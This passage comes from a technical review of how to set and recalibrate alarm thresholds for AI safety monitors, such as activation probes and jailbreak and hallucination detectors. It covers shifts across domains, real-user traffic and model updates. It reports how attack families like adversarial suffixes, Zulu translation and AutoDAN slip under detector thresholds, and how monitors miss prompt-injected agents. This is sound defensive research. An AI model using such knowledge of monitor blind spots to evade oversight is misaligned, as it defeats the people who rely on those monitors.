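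But the experiments do not test the guarantee. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration questions are too few for it, and they tuned the cutoff to produce the 10% rate instead of calculating the cutoff from the formula. The calibration set also needed labels, because a question qualified only if at least 18 of its 20 answers resembled a reference answer.

### An audit of four monitors

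*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, by Xueping Gao, tests certified thresholds on four tasks. Its monitors are probes trained on labelled examples, so its detection rates are not evidence about label-free detectors. But the threshold rule uses only the order of the benign scores, so it works the same way for entropy or a Mahalanobis distance.

On each of four tasks, Gao compared a probe on activations with a monitor that used only visible information, such as the text, and with a joint monitor that combined the two. The first task is to detect high-stakes requests. The second is to predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will refuse a request. The third is to predict whether an agent in AgentDojo will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. The fourth is to predict whether an agent will fail at a task in ST-WebAgentBench, which uses a customer-management website.

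Gao set thresholds for budgets of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, using benign units kept apart from the training data. The alarm unit was a single request in the first two tasks. In AgentDojo it was a case with ten attempts, and a case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered one. In ST-WebAgentBench it was a task template, which can produce many runs. The results for the activation probes were:

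| Task | Benign calibration units | Left above threshold (5% / 10% budget) | FPR and TPR at 5% budget | FPR and TPR at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0 / 2 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 11 / 27 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 1 / 4 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | No valid threshold | No alarms | No alarms |

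Gao had set a target of catching 80% of bad cases at both budgets, and none of the monitors met it. The joint monitors came closest, catching 64% and 74% on high-stakes requests and 72% and 78% on refusals. Activations helped on these two tasks, since the monitors without them caught only 38% on high-stakes requests and 61% on refusals at the 5% budget.

With only 69 benign units for high-stakes requests, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate (FPR) had to be the highest benign score. The actual FPR was 1%, well below the limit, so a larger calibration set would probably have allowed more detection. On the refusal task, with a 10% limit, using the certified threshold instead of the plain quantile reduced the share of refusals caught from 81.3% to 77.8%, but it also lowered the FPR from 11.4%, which was over the limit, to 8.7%.

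The refusal test was not fully independent, because 207 of its 969 requests also appeared in the training data, including 52 in the calibration set. On the other 762 requests, the activation probe caught slightly less, 70.7% and 76.6%, and stayed within both budgets.

In ST-WebAgentBench, 23 benign templates were too few for either budget, since even the 10% budget requires 29. Gao's procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao reports the resulting FPR of zero as an abstention rather than a success. The probe's AUROC on this task was 0.87. The shortage was easy to overlook because the test runs alone contained 2,237 scored actions, but actions from the same template are not independent.

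AgentDojo had enough calibration cases to set a threshold for the 10% budget, with 95% confidence that the false positive rate was at most 8.9%. On the test set, the activation probe flagged 14 of the 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%). The joint monitor and the monitor without activations each flagged 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms.

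A difference between the calibration and test sets is a likelier explanation than bad luck. They contained different user tasks, and AgentDojo spreads its tasks over several simulated workplaces. All the hijacked cases that the monitors caught at the 5% budget came from one of these, a Slack workspace. The probe had no false alarms at the stricter threshold, so all 14 of its false alarms at the looser one scored in the narrow range between the two, where only 3 of the 100 calibration cases had scored. No calculation on the calibration scores could have revealed how the test cases differed from them.

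## Testing the threshold on real users and new domains

AgentDojo's calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark, and a 10% budget still failed there. A deployed model's traffic can differ from the calibration set far more than those test cases did. The binomial calculation behind a certified threshold treats every calibration score as a random draw from future benign traffic. If the benign traffic is of another kind, the share above the threshold could be anything from 0% to 100%. Collecting more calibration data from the wrong source doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the share for that source.

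*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares texts rather than activations. Its threshold produced no alerts on 192 benign calibration replies from each of two models. If those replies were independent, the binomial calculation would put the FPR below 1.6% with 95% confidence. On 192 benign replies with new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. Setting the threshold that high also reduced the number of bad cases caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

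### Running the test

An operator can only find the FPR on new traffic by measuring it. The operator freezes the detector and its threshold, scores separate benign requests from each domain, and reports the share that raise an alarm, with a confidence interval. A domain can be a subject, a language, a customer or a type of task. Someone also has to read the flagged requests, because any bad ones left in the test set will count as false alarms.

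The interval matters because these tests are often small. If 25 of 500 benign requests raise an alarm, the measured FPR is 5%, with a 95% interval of 3.3% to 7.3%. If only 5 do, the interval is 0.3% to 2.3%, so 500 requests are too few to distinguish an FPR of 1% from one of 2%. Confirming the 0.005% budget from the million-request service would take about 60,000 benign requests from the domain with no alarms.

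### Jailbreak detectors on real-user prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues ran this test on five detectors and four models. They used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set each threshold for a 5% budget. They then scored 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages to chatbots.

Four of the detectors use model internals, and all four depend on some information about what bad requests or refusals look like. MTK and the linear probe use the same 1,600 labelled prompts, MTK as its reference bank and the probe as training data. GradSafe compares the new prompt's gradients, which describe how training on that prompt would change the model's weights, with those of example prompts labelled safe or unsafe. HiddenDetect compares the last token's activations with a "refusal vector", which represents answers that start with phrases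 like "I cannot". It needs no labelled prompt bank when scoring, but Zhang and colleagues class it among the methods that use jailbreak data. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, scores the prompt in stretches and needs no labels.

The table gives the FPR on ToxicChat with the Dolly thresholds.

| Detector | Labelled material behind the score | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
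| MTK | 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | The same 1,600 prompts | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | Safe and unsafe example prompts | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | Examples of refusals | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | None | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the twenty combinations exceeded the 5% budget, and the same number did on WildChat. Perplexity needs no labels, but it still overshot the budget by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5. HiddenDetect stayed closest to the budget, but it caught an average of only 13.1% of attacks on Llama-3 and 3.7% on Mistral.

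MTK on Llama-2 flagged 118 of the 500 ToxicChat prompts, or 23.6% (95% interval about 20% to 28%). A false positive rate of 5% would produce 25 alarms on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.9. The observed count is 19 standard deviations above that average, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

That calculation is a little unfair to the detector, because it assumes that the threshold's FPR on Dolly is exactly 5%. With only 200 calibration prompts, it could easily be 3% or 8%. A better calculation includes that uncertainty. If ToxicChat and Dolly prompts had the same score distribution, every ordering of the 700 scores would be equally likely. The threshold leaves 10 Dolly scores above it. For at least 118 ToxicChat scores to exceed it too, the top 128 scores must include at most 10 Dolly prompts, when the expected number is 128 × 200/700, or about 37.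 The probability of that is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{10}\frac{\binom{200}{j}\binom{500}{128-j}}{\binom{700}{128}} \approx 3\times10^{-10}$$

By the same reasoning, chance alone would push the measured rate above about 9% only one time in twenty. Most combinations in the table exceed that limit, and even MTK's smallest overshoot, 58 alarms on Llama-3, would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The thresholds were too low because Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the probe, one reason is that 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts also come from Dolly, so new Dolly prompts look especially normal. Perplexity doesn't use reference prompts. Its threshold was too low probably because real users write messier text than the people who compile instruction datasets.

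Tehabsim and colleagues got a lower false-positive rate (FPR) when they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat instead of Dolly, so the size of the calibration set was not the problem. Hidden attacks in the test data are also an unlikely explanation. WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically, so some alarms may have been correct, but removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little. MTK flagged 20% of WildChat prompts on Llama-2, and mislabelling could explain the excess only if about 75 of the 500 benign labels were wrong.

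Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but not perfectly. An operator without traffic yet is therefore better off calibrating on public chat logs than on a curated dataset, then recalibrating once real requests arrive.

### What recalibration costs

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This lowered MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also reduced detection. MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The linear probe's average on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%, and perplexity's on Llama-2 fell from 34.3% to 25.2%. The higher rates came from thresholds that exceeded the FPR budget, so calibrating on curated prompts can overstate the detection an operator could achieve at the stated FPR.

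The averages also hide families that a detector ranks well and almost never catches. With the new thresholds, MTK had these results:

| Model | Attack family | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | SAA (adversarial suffix) | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Llama-2 | Zulu (translation into Zulu) | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
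| Mistral | DrAttack (request split into parts) | 0.928 | 12.4% |

If benign and attack scores followed bell curves of equal spread, the detector would catch 73% of SAA prompts on Llama-2. It caught only 57 of 500 because the real scores are bunched just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch all 500 would have raised the FPR only from 5.4% to 7.6%, or 11 more false alarms in 500 benign prompts. But this would tune the threshold to one known attack, and the next attack's scores could be bunched just below the new threshold. The original result is also fragile because the SAA scores are so close together. With a calibration set of 200, sampling error alone could put the FPR at 4% or at 8%, which would determine whether the detector catches nearly none of these prompts or all of them.

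Tehabsim and colleagues checked whether the failure was specific to the SAA data, whose prompts all share one underlying request. They attached the published suffixes to 850 different harmful requests. MTK detected 93.5% of these requests on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3 without the suffixes, but only 11.2% and 0.7% with them. The suffixes were therefore enough to hide requests that MTK could otherwise detect.

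Such gaps weren't unique to MTK. Of the 16 pairings of the four internal detectors with the four models, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but detection below 20%. Leaving out SAA, 9 pairings still did, mostly because of Zulu.

Useful detection is much harder to achieve with a 1% budget than with a 5% budget. The table shows average detection across the twelve families at the 1% and 5% budgets, with thresholds set on ToxicChat.

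| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

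No internal detector caught more than 41.6% on average, and MTK on Llama-3 caught only 17.4% despite an average AUROC of 0.962. MTK's 36.9% on Vicuna overstates its performance at this budget, because its measured FPR there was 2.0%. On SAA, the internal detectors caught almost nothing at this budget, except for GradSafe, which caught 9.8% on Vicuna.

These figures are for attack prompts, many of which would not have led to harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of being usable for harm. But the attackers did not try to evade the detectors, which makes the low detection rates more worrying.

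### Changing the reference data

Recalibration changes the threshold but not the scores. An operator could instead try to fix a gap in detection by changing the reference data. In the Llama-3 experiment, 200 SAA-shaped prompts in MTK's bank raised SAA detection from 0.2% to 100%. The same replacement had very different effects on other models. Each cell below gives SAA detection followed by average detection of the other eleven families, averaged over three banks with the threshold reset each time.

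| Change to the bank | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary malicious prompts | 0.0% / 55.5% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-shaped prompts | 70.6% / 56.4% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Mistral, adding examples of the attack lowered detection of that attack and nearly eliminated detection of everything else. This is probably because MTK measures maliciousness only indirectly. Its anomaly detector looks for unusual patterns in how benign and malicious reference prompts interleave around the new prompt, and the added examples change those patterns for benign prompts too.

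Detection also depends on random choices. Redrawing the bank while keeping the test prompts and the anomaly detector's random settings fixed moved SAA detection on Mistral anywhere between 0% and 100%. The random seeds that came with MTK's code gave unusually good results, ranking first of 50 runs by average AUROC for three models and second for the fourth. On Llama-2, part of the variation came from badly formatted entries in the malicious data. Banks that happened to contain more of these entries ranked SAA prompts better. Operators of such detectors should therefore test several draws of the reference data, each with its own threshold.

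### Different subjects, different scores

Benign scores can shift when curated prompts give way to real users, and they can also differ between subjects within a single service. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, measured the differences between subjects across 20 areas of regulation, such as data protection and healthcare. They used ten labelled pairs to find the direction from the average rule-breaking example to the average compliant one, and scored each text by where its activations fell along that direction.

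Applying each domain's direction and threshold to every other domain gave 380 ordered pairs. Ranking was almost as good, with the average AUROC falling from 0.952 to 0.943. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate were less reliable. The median pair had a false positive rate of 7%, but in the worst 5% of pairs it was at least 26%.

Entropy scores also vary between topics. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed the semantic entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TruthfulQA questions about health, nutrition, sociology, law, fiction and the paranormal in *Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents*. The medians and spreads differed noticeably between topics but were fairly stable within each one. Five of the six topics also had outliers far above the rest. Liu and colleagues conclude that a fixed threshold on semantic entropy is not enough.

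But their data mix correct and hallucinated answers, so the plots don't show how much the FPR would change. A subject could have a higher median because the model gets more of its questions wrong. Comparing only the correct answers would rule this out. They propose keeping a separate store for each domain, containing questions that made the model hallucinate, and comparing each new question with its nearest neighbours there. Building the stores requires labels, which come from GPT-4 judging the answers and a person reviewing the uncertain cases.

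Error rates can dominate the results of a transfer test. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six ways of detecting hallucinations, including semantic entropy, on answers from four small models. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, giving 200 answers per dataset. The models got 2.5% of the answers wrong on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 74% on Natural Questions (real search queries) and 93% on TruthfulQA.

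For each dataset, Cherif chose the threshold that maximised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and then applied it to all three datasets. The table gives the resulting F1, averaged over the six methods. For comparison, the last row gives the F1 calculated for raising an alarm on every answer. In that case, precision equals the error rate $\pi$ and the detection rate is 1, so F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$.

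| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The thresholds from the two error-prone datasets did about as well as flagging everything, or worse. TruthfulQA's own threshold reached only 0.85 there, which is odd because a sufficiently low threshold would have scored 0.96. Cherif recognises that the transfer pattern mainly follows the error rates, and recommends a separate threshold for each domain. But these results give little evidence about whether the scores themselves shift between domains, because a threshold that maximises F1 moves with the error rate even if correct and wrong answers have the same score distributions in every domain.

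A threshold based on the FPR avoids that problem, provided that the calibration set contains only correct answers. Finding enough of them can be hard. Certifying that the FPR is at most 5% requires at least 59 correct answers, but at these error rates, 200 answers include only about 52 correct ones on Natural Questions and 14 on TruthfulQA. Flagging the top 5% of all answers without checking which are correct would be no better, because with 93% of answers wrong, as on TruthfulQA, even a perfect detector would catch only 5.4% of the wrong ones.

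Another problem with semantic entropy in Cherif's tests was that its direction changed between datasets. On ARC-Challenge its AUROC was 0.30, meaning correct answers tended to have higher entropy than wrong ones, while on TruthfulQA it was about 0.55. The ARC-Challenge figure rests on only five wrong answers, but no threshold for a one-sided alarm would work with a reversal like that.

### One threshold or several

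An operator whose domains differ has four options. In this invented example, 90% of a service's benign requests are general chat and 10% are legal questions. Scores for both kinds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but legal questions score 1 higher on average. Within each domain, bad requests score 1.81 higher on average than benign ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. The budget is 5%.

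| Rule | FPR on chat | FPR on legal | TPR on chat | TPR on legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled threshold | 3.3% | 20% | 49% | 84% |
| One threshold per domain | 5% | 5% | 57% | 57% |
| Worst-domain threshold for all | 0.4% | 5% | 20% | 57% |
| No alarms on legal questions | 5% | 0% | 57% | 0% |

**A pooled threshold** comes from a calibration set that mixes the domains in the same proportions as the traffic. It requires the least data and keeps the overall FPR at 5%, but only while the mix stays the same. Legal questions also trigger false alarms six times as often as other questions. If they grew to half of the traffic, the overall FPR would rise to 11.7%, even if no domain's scores changed.

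**A threshold per domain** is fairest and usually detects the most, and Sadhu and colleagues recommend it, but it needs more data. Certifying a 5% budget with 95% confidence takes at least 59 benign requests per domain, or 1,180 for 20 domains. A 1% budget takes at least 299 per domain, or 5,980 in total. Even then, each domain has up to a 5% chance of being over budget, so one of the 20 could well be. For 95% confidence in all 20 at once, the minimum per domain rises to 117 for a 5% budget and 597 for a 1% budget. The monitor also has to recognise the domain of each request, and an attacker who can disguise a request as a legal question gets the legal domain's more lenient threshold.

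Using too little of that data can leave the FPR well above its target. *SynthSentry* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each domain in a detector of machine-written text in training data. When it used the same 15 documents per domain to fit the detector and set the threshold, the FPR was 21% in three domains instead of 5%. Lowering the target to 1% barely helped, presumably because the threshold was already close to the highest of the 15 scores. A separate calibration pool of 100 documents per domain brought the FPR close to 5% for some kinds of text. Most of the documents were generated from templates, so real ones may need larger pools.

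**A worst-domain threshold** is the highest of the separate thresholds, applied to everything. The monitor doesn't have to identify domains, and the FPR stays within budget in every domain the operator has tested, whatever the mix. In the example, though, detection on chat falls from 57% to 20%.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for seven monitors, three of which read activations, to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of chatbot conversations, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. So even two sets of real-user prompts can differ enough to make a monitor exceed a strict limit on false alarms. One difference between these two was language, with 46% of the WildChat prompts in English and 79% of the LMSYS ones.

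Thresholds raised to flag 1% of LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. Karne tested both settings on 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were reworded more softly. A linear probe caught 74 of them with the WildChat threshold and 18 with the LMSYS one. For a probe that weights tokens by attention, catches fell from 85 to 16. Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples, had a smaller drop, from 83 to 61.

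**Abstaining** means raising no alarms in a domain until there is enough data to set a threshold, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* does for its web agent. This avoids making unsupported claims about false alarms, but it leaves the domain unmonitored unless another monitor, such as a language model that reads the text, covers it.

The wait can be short if the false-alarm budget is loose. A domain with ten benign requests a day supplies 59 in six days and 299 in a month, though checking them takes additional time. The operator could use the worst-domain threshold in the meantime, but it carries no guarantee, because the new domain may be worse than all the old ones. That risk is greatest for one-class detectors whose reference data don't include the new domain.

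## Recalibrating after the model changes

Anomaly scores can drift when the model changes, as well as when its users do. Fine-tuning a model, compressing it or replacing it with a new release can change the activations that a request produces. The same benign requests then get different scores, while the threshold stays the same.

### What an update does to scores

An update can shift the benign distribution, stretch it, or destroy the separation between benign and bad scores. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold for a 1% budget is 2.33. If the update changes the mean to $\delta$ and the standard deviation to $s$, the new FPR is

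$$\text{FPR} = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{2.33-\delta}{s}\right)$$

| Change in benign scores | FPR at the old threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 3.4% |
| Up by a full standard deviation | 9.2% |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.2% |
| 20% wider spread | 2.6% |

The same shift multiplies the FPR by more when the budget is stricter. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies it by 2.5 at a 5% budget, by 3.4 at 1% and by 7 at 0.005%.

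If the bad scores shift by the same amount as the benign ones, the AUROC doesn't change. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 whose benign and bad scores follow bell curves of equal spread, an upward shift of one standard deviation also raises the TPR from 30% to 69%. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation restores both rates. If the update instead makes benign and bad scores overlap more, the AUROC falls, and no threshold can recover the lost detection.

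### Frozen monitors on updated models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often updates damage this separation. Duan trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model should refuse, then updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. There were 2,520 cases, one for each combination of model, task, update, layer and training sample.

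The updates were either quantisation or fine-tuning. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to reduce the resources needed to run it. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Some versions merged the new weights into the originals, and QLoRA trained the new weights on top of a quantised model. A large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

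| Update | Cases | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | 240 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation adjusted to activations | 120 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation probably does less damage because its designers try to keep the model's behaviour the same, whereas fine-tuning is supposed to change it. The damage also depended on the task, with large drops in 57% of the cases for personal information but only 8% for refusals.

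Duan also measured the detection rate at a fixed FPR, which amounts to resetting the threshold after each update. Across all the updates, the median drop in detection rate for harmful requests was 10 percentage points at a 1% FPR and 8.7 points at 5%. For personal information, it was 6.7 and 13.8 points. Recalibration can't recover these losses, but in 42 cases Duan trained a new probe on the updated activations, which typically regained 98% of the lost AUROC. Most of the information was therefore still in the activations, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it.

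The AUROC doesn't detect the other kind of damage, in which the probe still ranks inputs well but the threshold no longer gives the intended FPR. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this by freezing both the probe and a threshold set for a 1% FPR. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates between publicly released models. The FPR at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes needed attention.

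The largest rise in the false positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The AUROC fell by only 0.006. Between two releases of the instruction-following version, the false positive rate instead fell by about 95%, but detection also dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC. An operator might have mistaken the drop in alarms for an improvement.

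The formula's shift and spread explain most of the change in FPR. Shire and Kim checked 63 combinations of update and layer. Adjusting the old scores for the new mean and standard deviation reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of them, compared with 46 when they adjusted only the mean. The fit was poorer among the 22 combinations where the FPR had changed substantially. Adjusting both succeeded in 17 of these, and adjusting only the mean succeeded in 9.

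Even a small update can make an alarm threshold invalid. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for just 25 steps on safety data, and the false positive rate at the worst layer rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. Longer training did not make either result worse. They trained each version only once, so the exact multiples may not be repeatable, but the length of a fine-tuning run is a poor guide to whether a threshold is still valid.

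### Realigning activations

If an update mostly moves information around inside the activations, the operator may be able to move it back. Duan's label-free realignment does this in four steps:

1. Collect ordinary prompts, without labels.
2. Run each prompt through the old and the new model, and save the activations from the same layer and token. This gives pairs of vectors, $v_i$ from the old model and $u_i$ from the new one.
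3. Find a matrix $A$ that makes $Au_i$ as close as possible to $v_i$ across all the pairs.
4. For each new request, multiply the new model's activations by $A$ and give the result to the old detector.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the update swaps them, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). The swap is visible in the pairs, and $A$ reverses it. The old detector then receives (3, 1) again, without anyone having to label the prompt.

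Duan tested realignment on 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. For personal information, it brought the AUROC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Deliberately mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the method depended on comparing the same prompt in both models. The standard for success was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

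A realigned detector also needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim kept the old threshold and fitted $A$ in two ways. The FPR was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests when they used ridge regression, which penalises large entries in $A$, and in 13 of 27 when they only allowed $A$ to rotate or reflect the activations.

Resetting only the threshold controlled false alarms better. Shire and Kim tried this in nine tests, rescoring 1,000 stored benign prompts on the updated model and choosing a new threshold for a 1% false positive rate (FPR). The average FPR on other benign prompts was then between 0.98% and 1.02%. For the worst-affected Mistral update, detection was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

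### Label-free scores after an update

Duan's monitors and those of Shire and Kim were all trained probes. No one appears to have published a test of how a label-free activation score performs when its threshold is frozen and the model is then updated, so the effect has to be estimated.

A Mahalanobis distance from a benign mean could be less stable than a linear probe's score, because it can change when activations move in any direction, while the probe's score changes only when they move along the probe's direction. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning tests, the average benign activation moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction. In the mildest case it moved by a total of 16 standard deviations, spread over 4,096 dimensions, and the probe's detection rate rose by only 3 points.

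That movement would add 16², or about 260, to the average squared distance if a diagonal Mahalanobis detector kept its old mean. Under the chi-squared formula, the average for benign prompts would rise from 4,096 to about 4,356, past the 1% threshold of 4,310, and more than half of benign prompts would raise alarms. Real distances vary more than the formula assumes, so the alarm rate would probably rise less than this, but an operator should not expect a distance threshold to remain valid after fine-tuning.

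One-class detectors are easy to rebuild. Min and colleagues applied their method, which uses 200 examples, to 56 backdoored models without tuning it to any of them. Rebuilding a trained probe also takes labelled examples, but the operator can reuse the old ones if the labels describe the prompts. Labels that describe a model's answers, such as "hallucinated", have to be redone because the new model gives different answers.

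### Moving to another model

Switching to a model from a different family disrupts trained detectors more, because the two models' activation dimensions have no common meaning. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested hallucination detectors on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. They trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third, using seven datasets of questions, mathematics, code and agent tasks. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the eight models.

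| Detector | Uses labels | AUROC on an unfamiliar family |
|---|---|---|
| Four existing trained detectors | Yes | 0.49–0.52 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.64–0.67 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.68–0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.69–0.72 |
| CHORD | Yes | 0.79–0.83 |

The existing trained detectors, including the Laplacian eigenvalue probe and semantic entropy probes, did no better than guessing. The label-free scores kept working because they are computed from the new model's probabilities or activations.

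CHORD is also a trained detector, but it learns from relations between layers, tokens and blocks of activations rather than from the activations' raw positions. During training, it repeatedly treats one of the training models as unfamiliar and favours changes that also help on that model. Its results suggest that the other trained detectors failed because they learned from raw positions, not because they used labels. But Deng and colleagues report only AUROCs, so there is no evidence that a threshold set on one model family would work on another, even for the label-free scores.

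A threshold set on one model probably could not be reused on another. *CANARY* (2026) describes a label-free score that compares a model before and after fine-tuning to detect contaminated training data. The score's standard deviation was 0.59 on one model and 578 on another. A different detector, discussed in the next section, needed thresholds between 18.9 and 2,094 across six models.

A detector fitted to a base model can miss most harmful prompts when used on the instruction-trained version of the same model. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found the direction that best separated harmful from benign prompts in each of four small base models, then tested it on that model's instruction-trained version. In three families, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was at most 7 percentage points lower than with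 a direction fitted to the instruction-trained version. In Gemma-3, the detection rate was 17.5% instead of 75.1%, although the AUROC was still 0.92.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) provides a rare test of a fixed threshold across many models. It describes a check for models whose safety training has been removed. The check runs 16 pairs of similar harmful and benign prompts through a model and measures how many standard deviations separate the two groups' activations. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5. The check uses labelled prompts and scores whole models rather than individual requests.

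Messenger tested the check on 14 models, each time choosing the thresholds from the other 13. The check's verdict matched the model's category in 10 cases. In two of the four mismatches, the category was arguably wrong, because the check gave a worse verdict and the model did comply with more than 90% of harmful requests. The other two were modified models that passed the check but complied with nearly everything.

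The passing threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out, and resampling the 16 pairs gave intervals typically 3.4 wide. Fourteen models and 16 pairs are too few to set a universal threshold. Compressing one model to 4 bits reduced its separation only from 5.67 to 5.42, which fits Duan's finding that quantisation is fairly safe.

### A recalibration procedure

An operator can decide in advance which changes require work:

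| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New release, fine-tuning or added weights | Full recalibration |
| New system prompt or chat template | Full recalibration |
| New sampling temperature | Full recalibration for scores that compare sampled answers |
| Quantisation | Rescore stored prompts, and recalibrate if the FPR has moved |
| Different type of GPU | Quick check |

Templates are on the list because they add text to every request. In three of Shire and Kim's updates, the template or system prompt changed along with the weights, and the probe then flagged 2.4 to 10.4 times as many harmless prompts that sound dangerous as before. Shire and Kim could not separate the effect of the template or prompt change from that of the new weights. Changing the GPU altered the FPR by less than 0.3% of its value on the one model where they tested this.

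Before an update goes live, the operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and counts how many score above the old threshold. This requires keeping the prompts themselves, because their old scores are of no use. If the score is computed from the model's answers, the new model must also generate new ones. Shire and Kim found that this count identified 94% of the cases where the FPR had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC identified 2%. The count also correctly cleared 89% of the remaining cases.

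To recalibrate a one-class detector fully, the operator first re-estimates its means, spreads or clusters from its reference data. The operator then freezes the detector and calculates a certified threshold from a separate calibration set. Finally, the operator runs a small stored set of labelled bad cases through the new model to check how many the detector catches at the new threshold. If detection has fallen, the operator can try realignment, retrain the probe or choose another signal.

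### Watching the daily alarm count

Some changes arrive unannounced, so the operator also needs a control chart, which plots the number of alarms each day against the range that chance would produce. With 100,000 benign requests and a 1% FPR, the expected number is 1,000 and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} = 31.5$$

For a mean of 1,000 alarms a day, limits three standard deviations away are about 906 and 1,094. If requests are independent, the daily count would exceed the upper limit by chance about once in two years. A count below the lower limit matters as much, since the Mistral update that halved detection would have cut the count to about 50.

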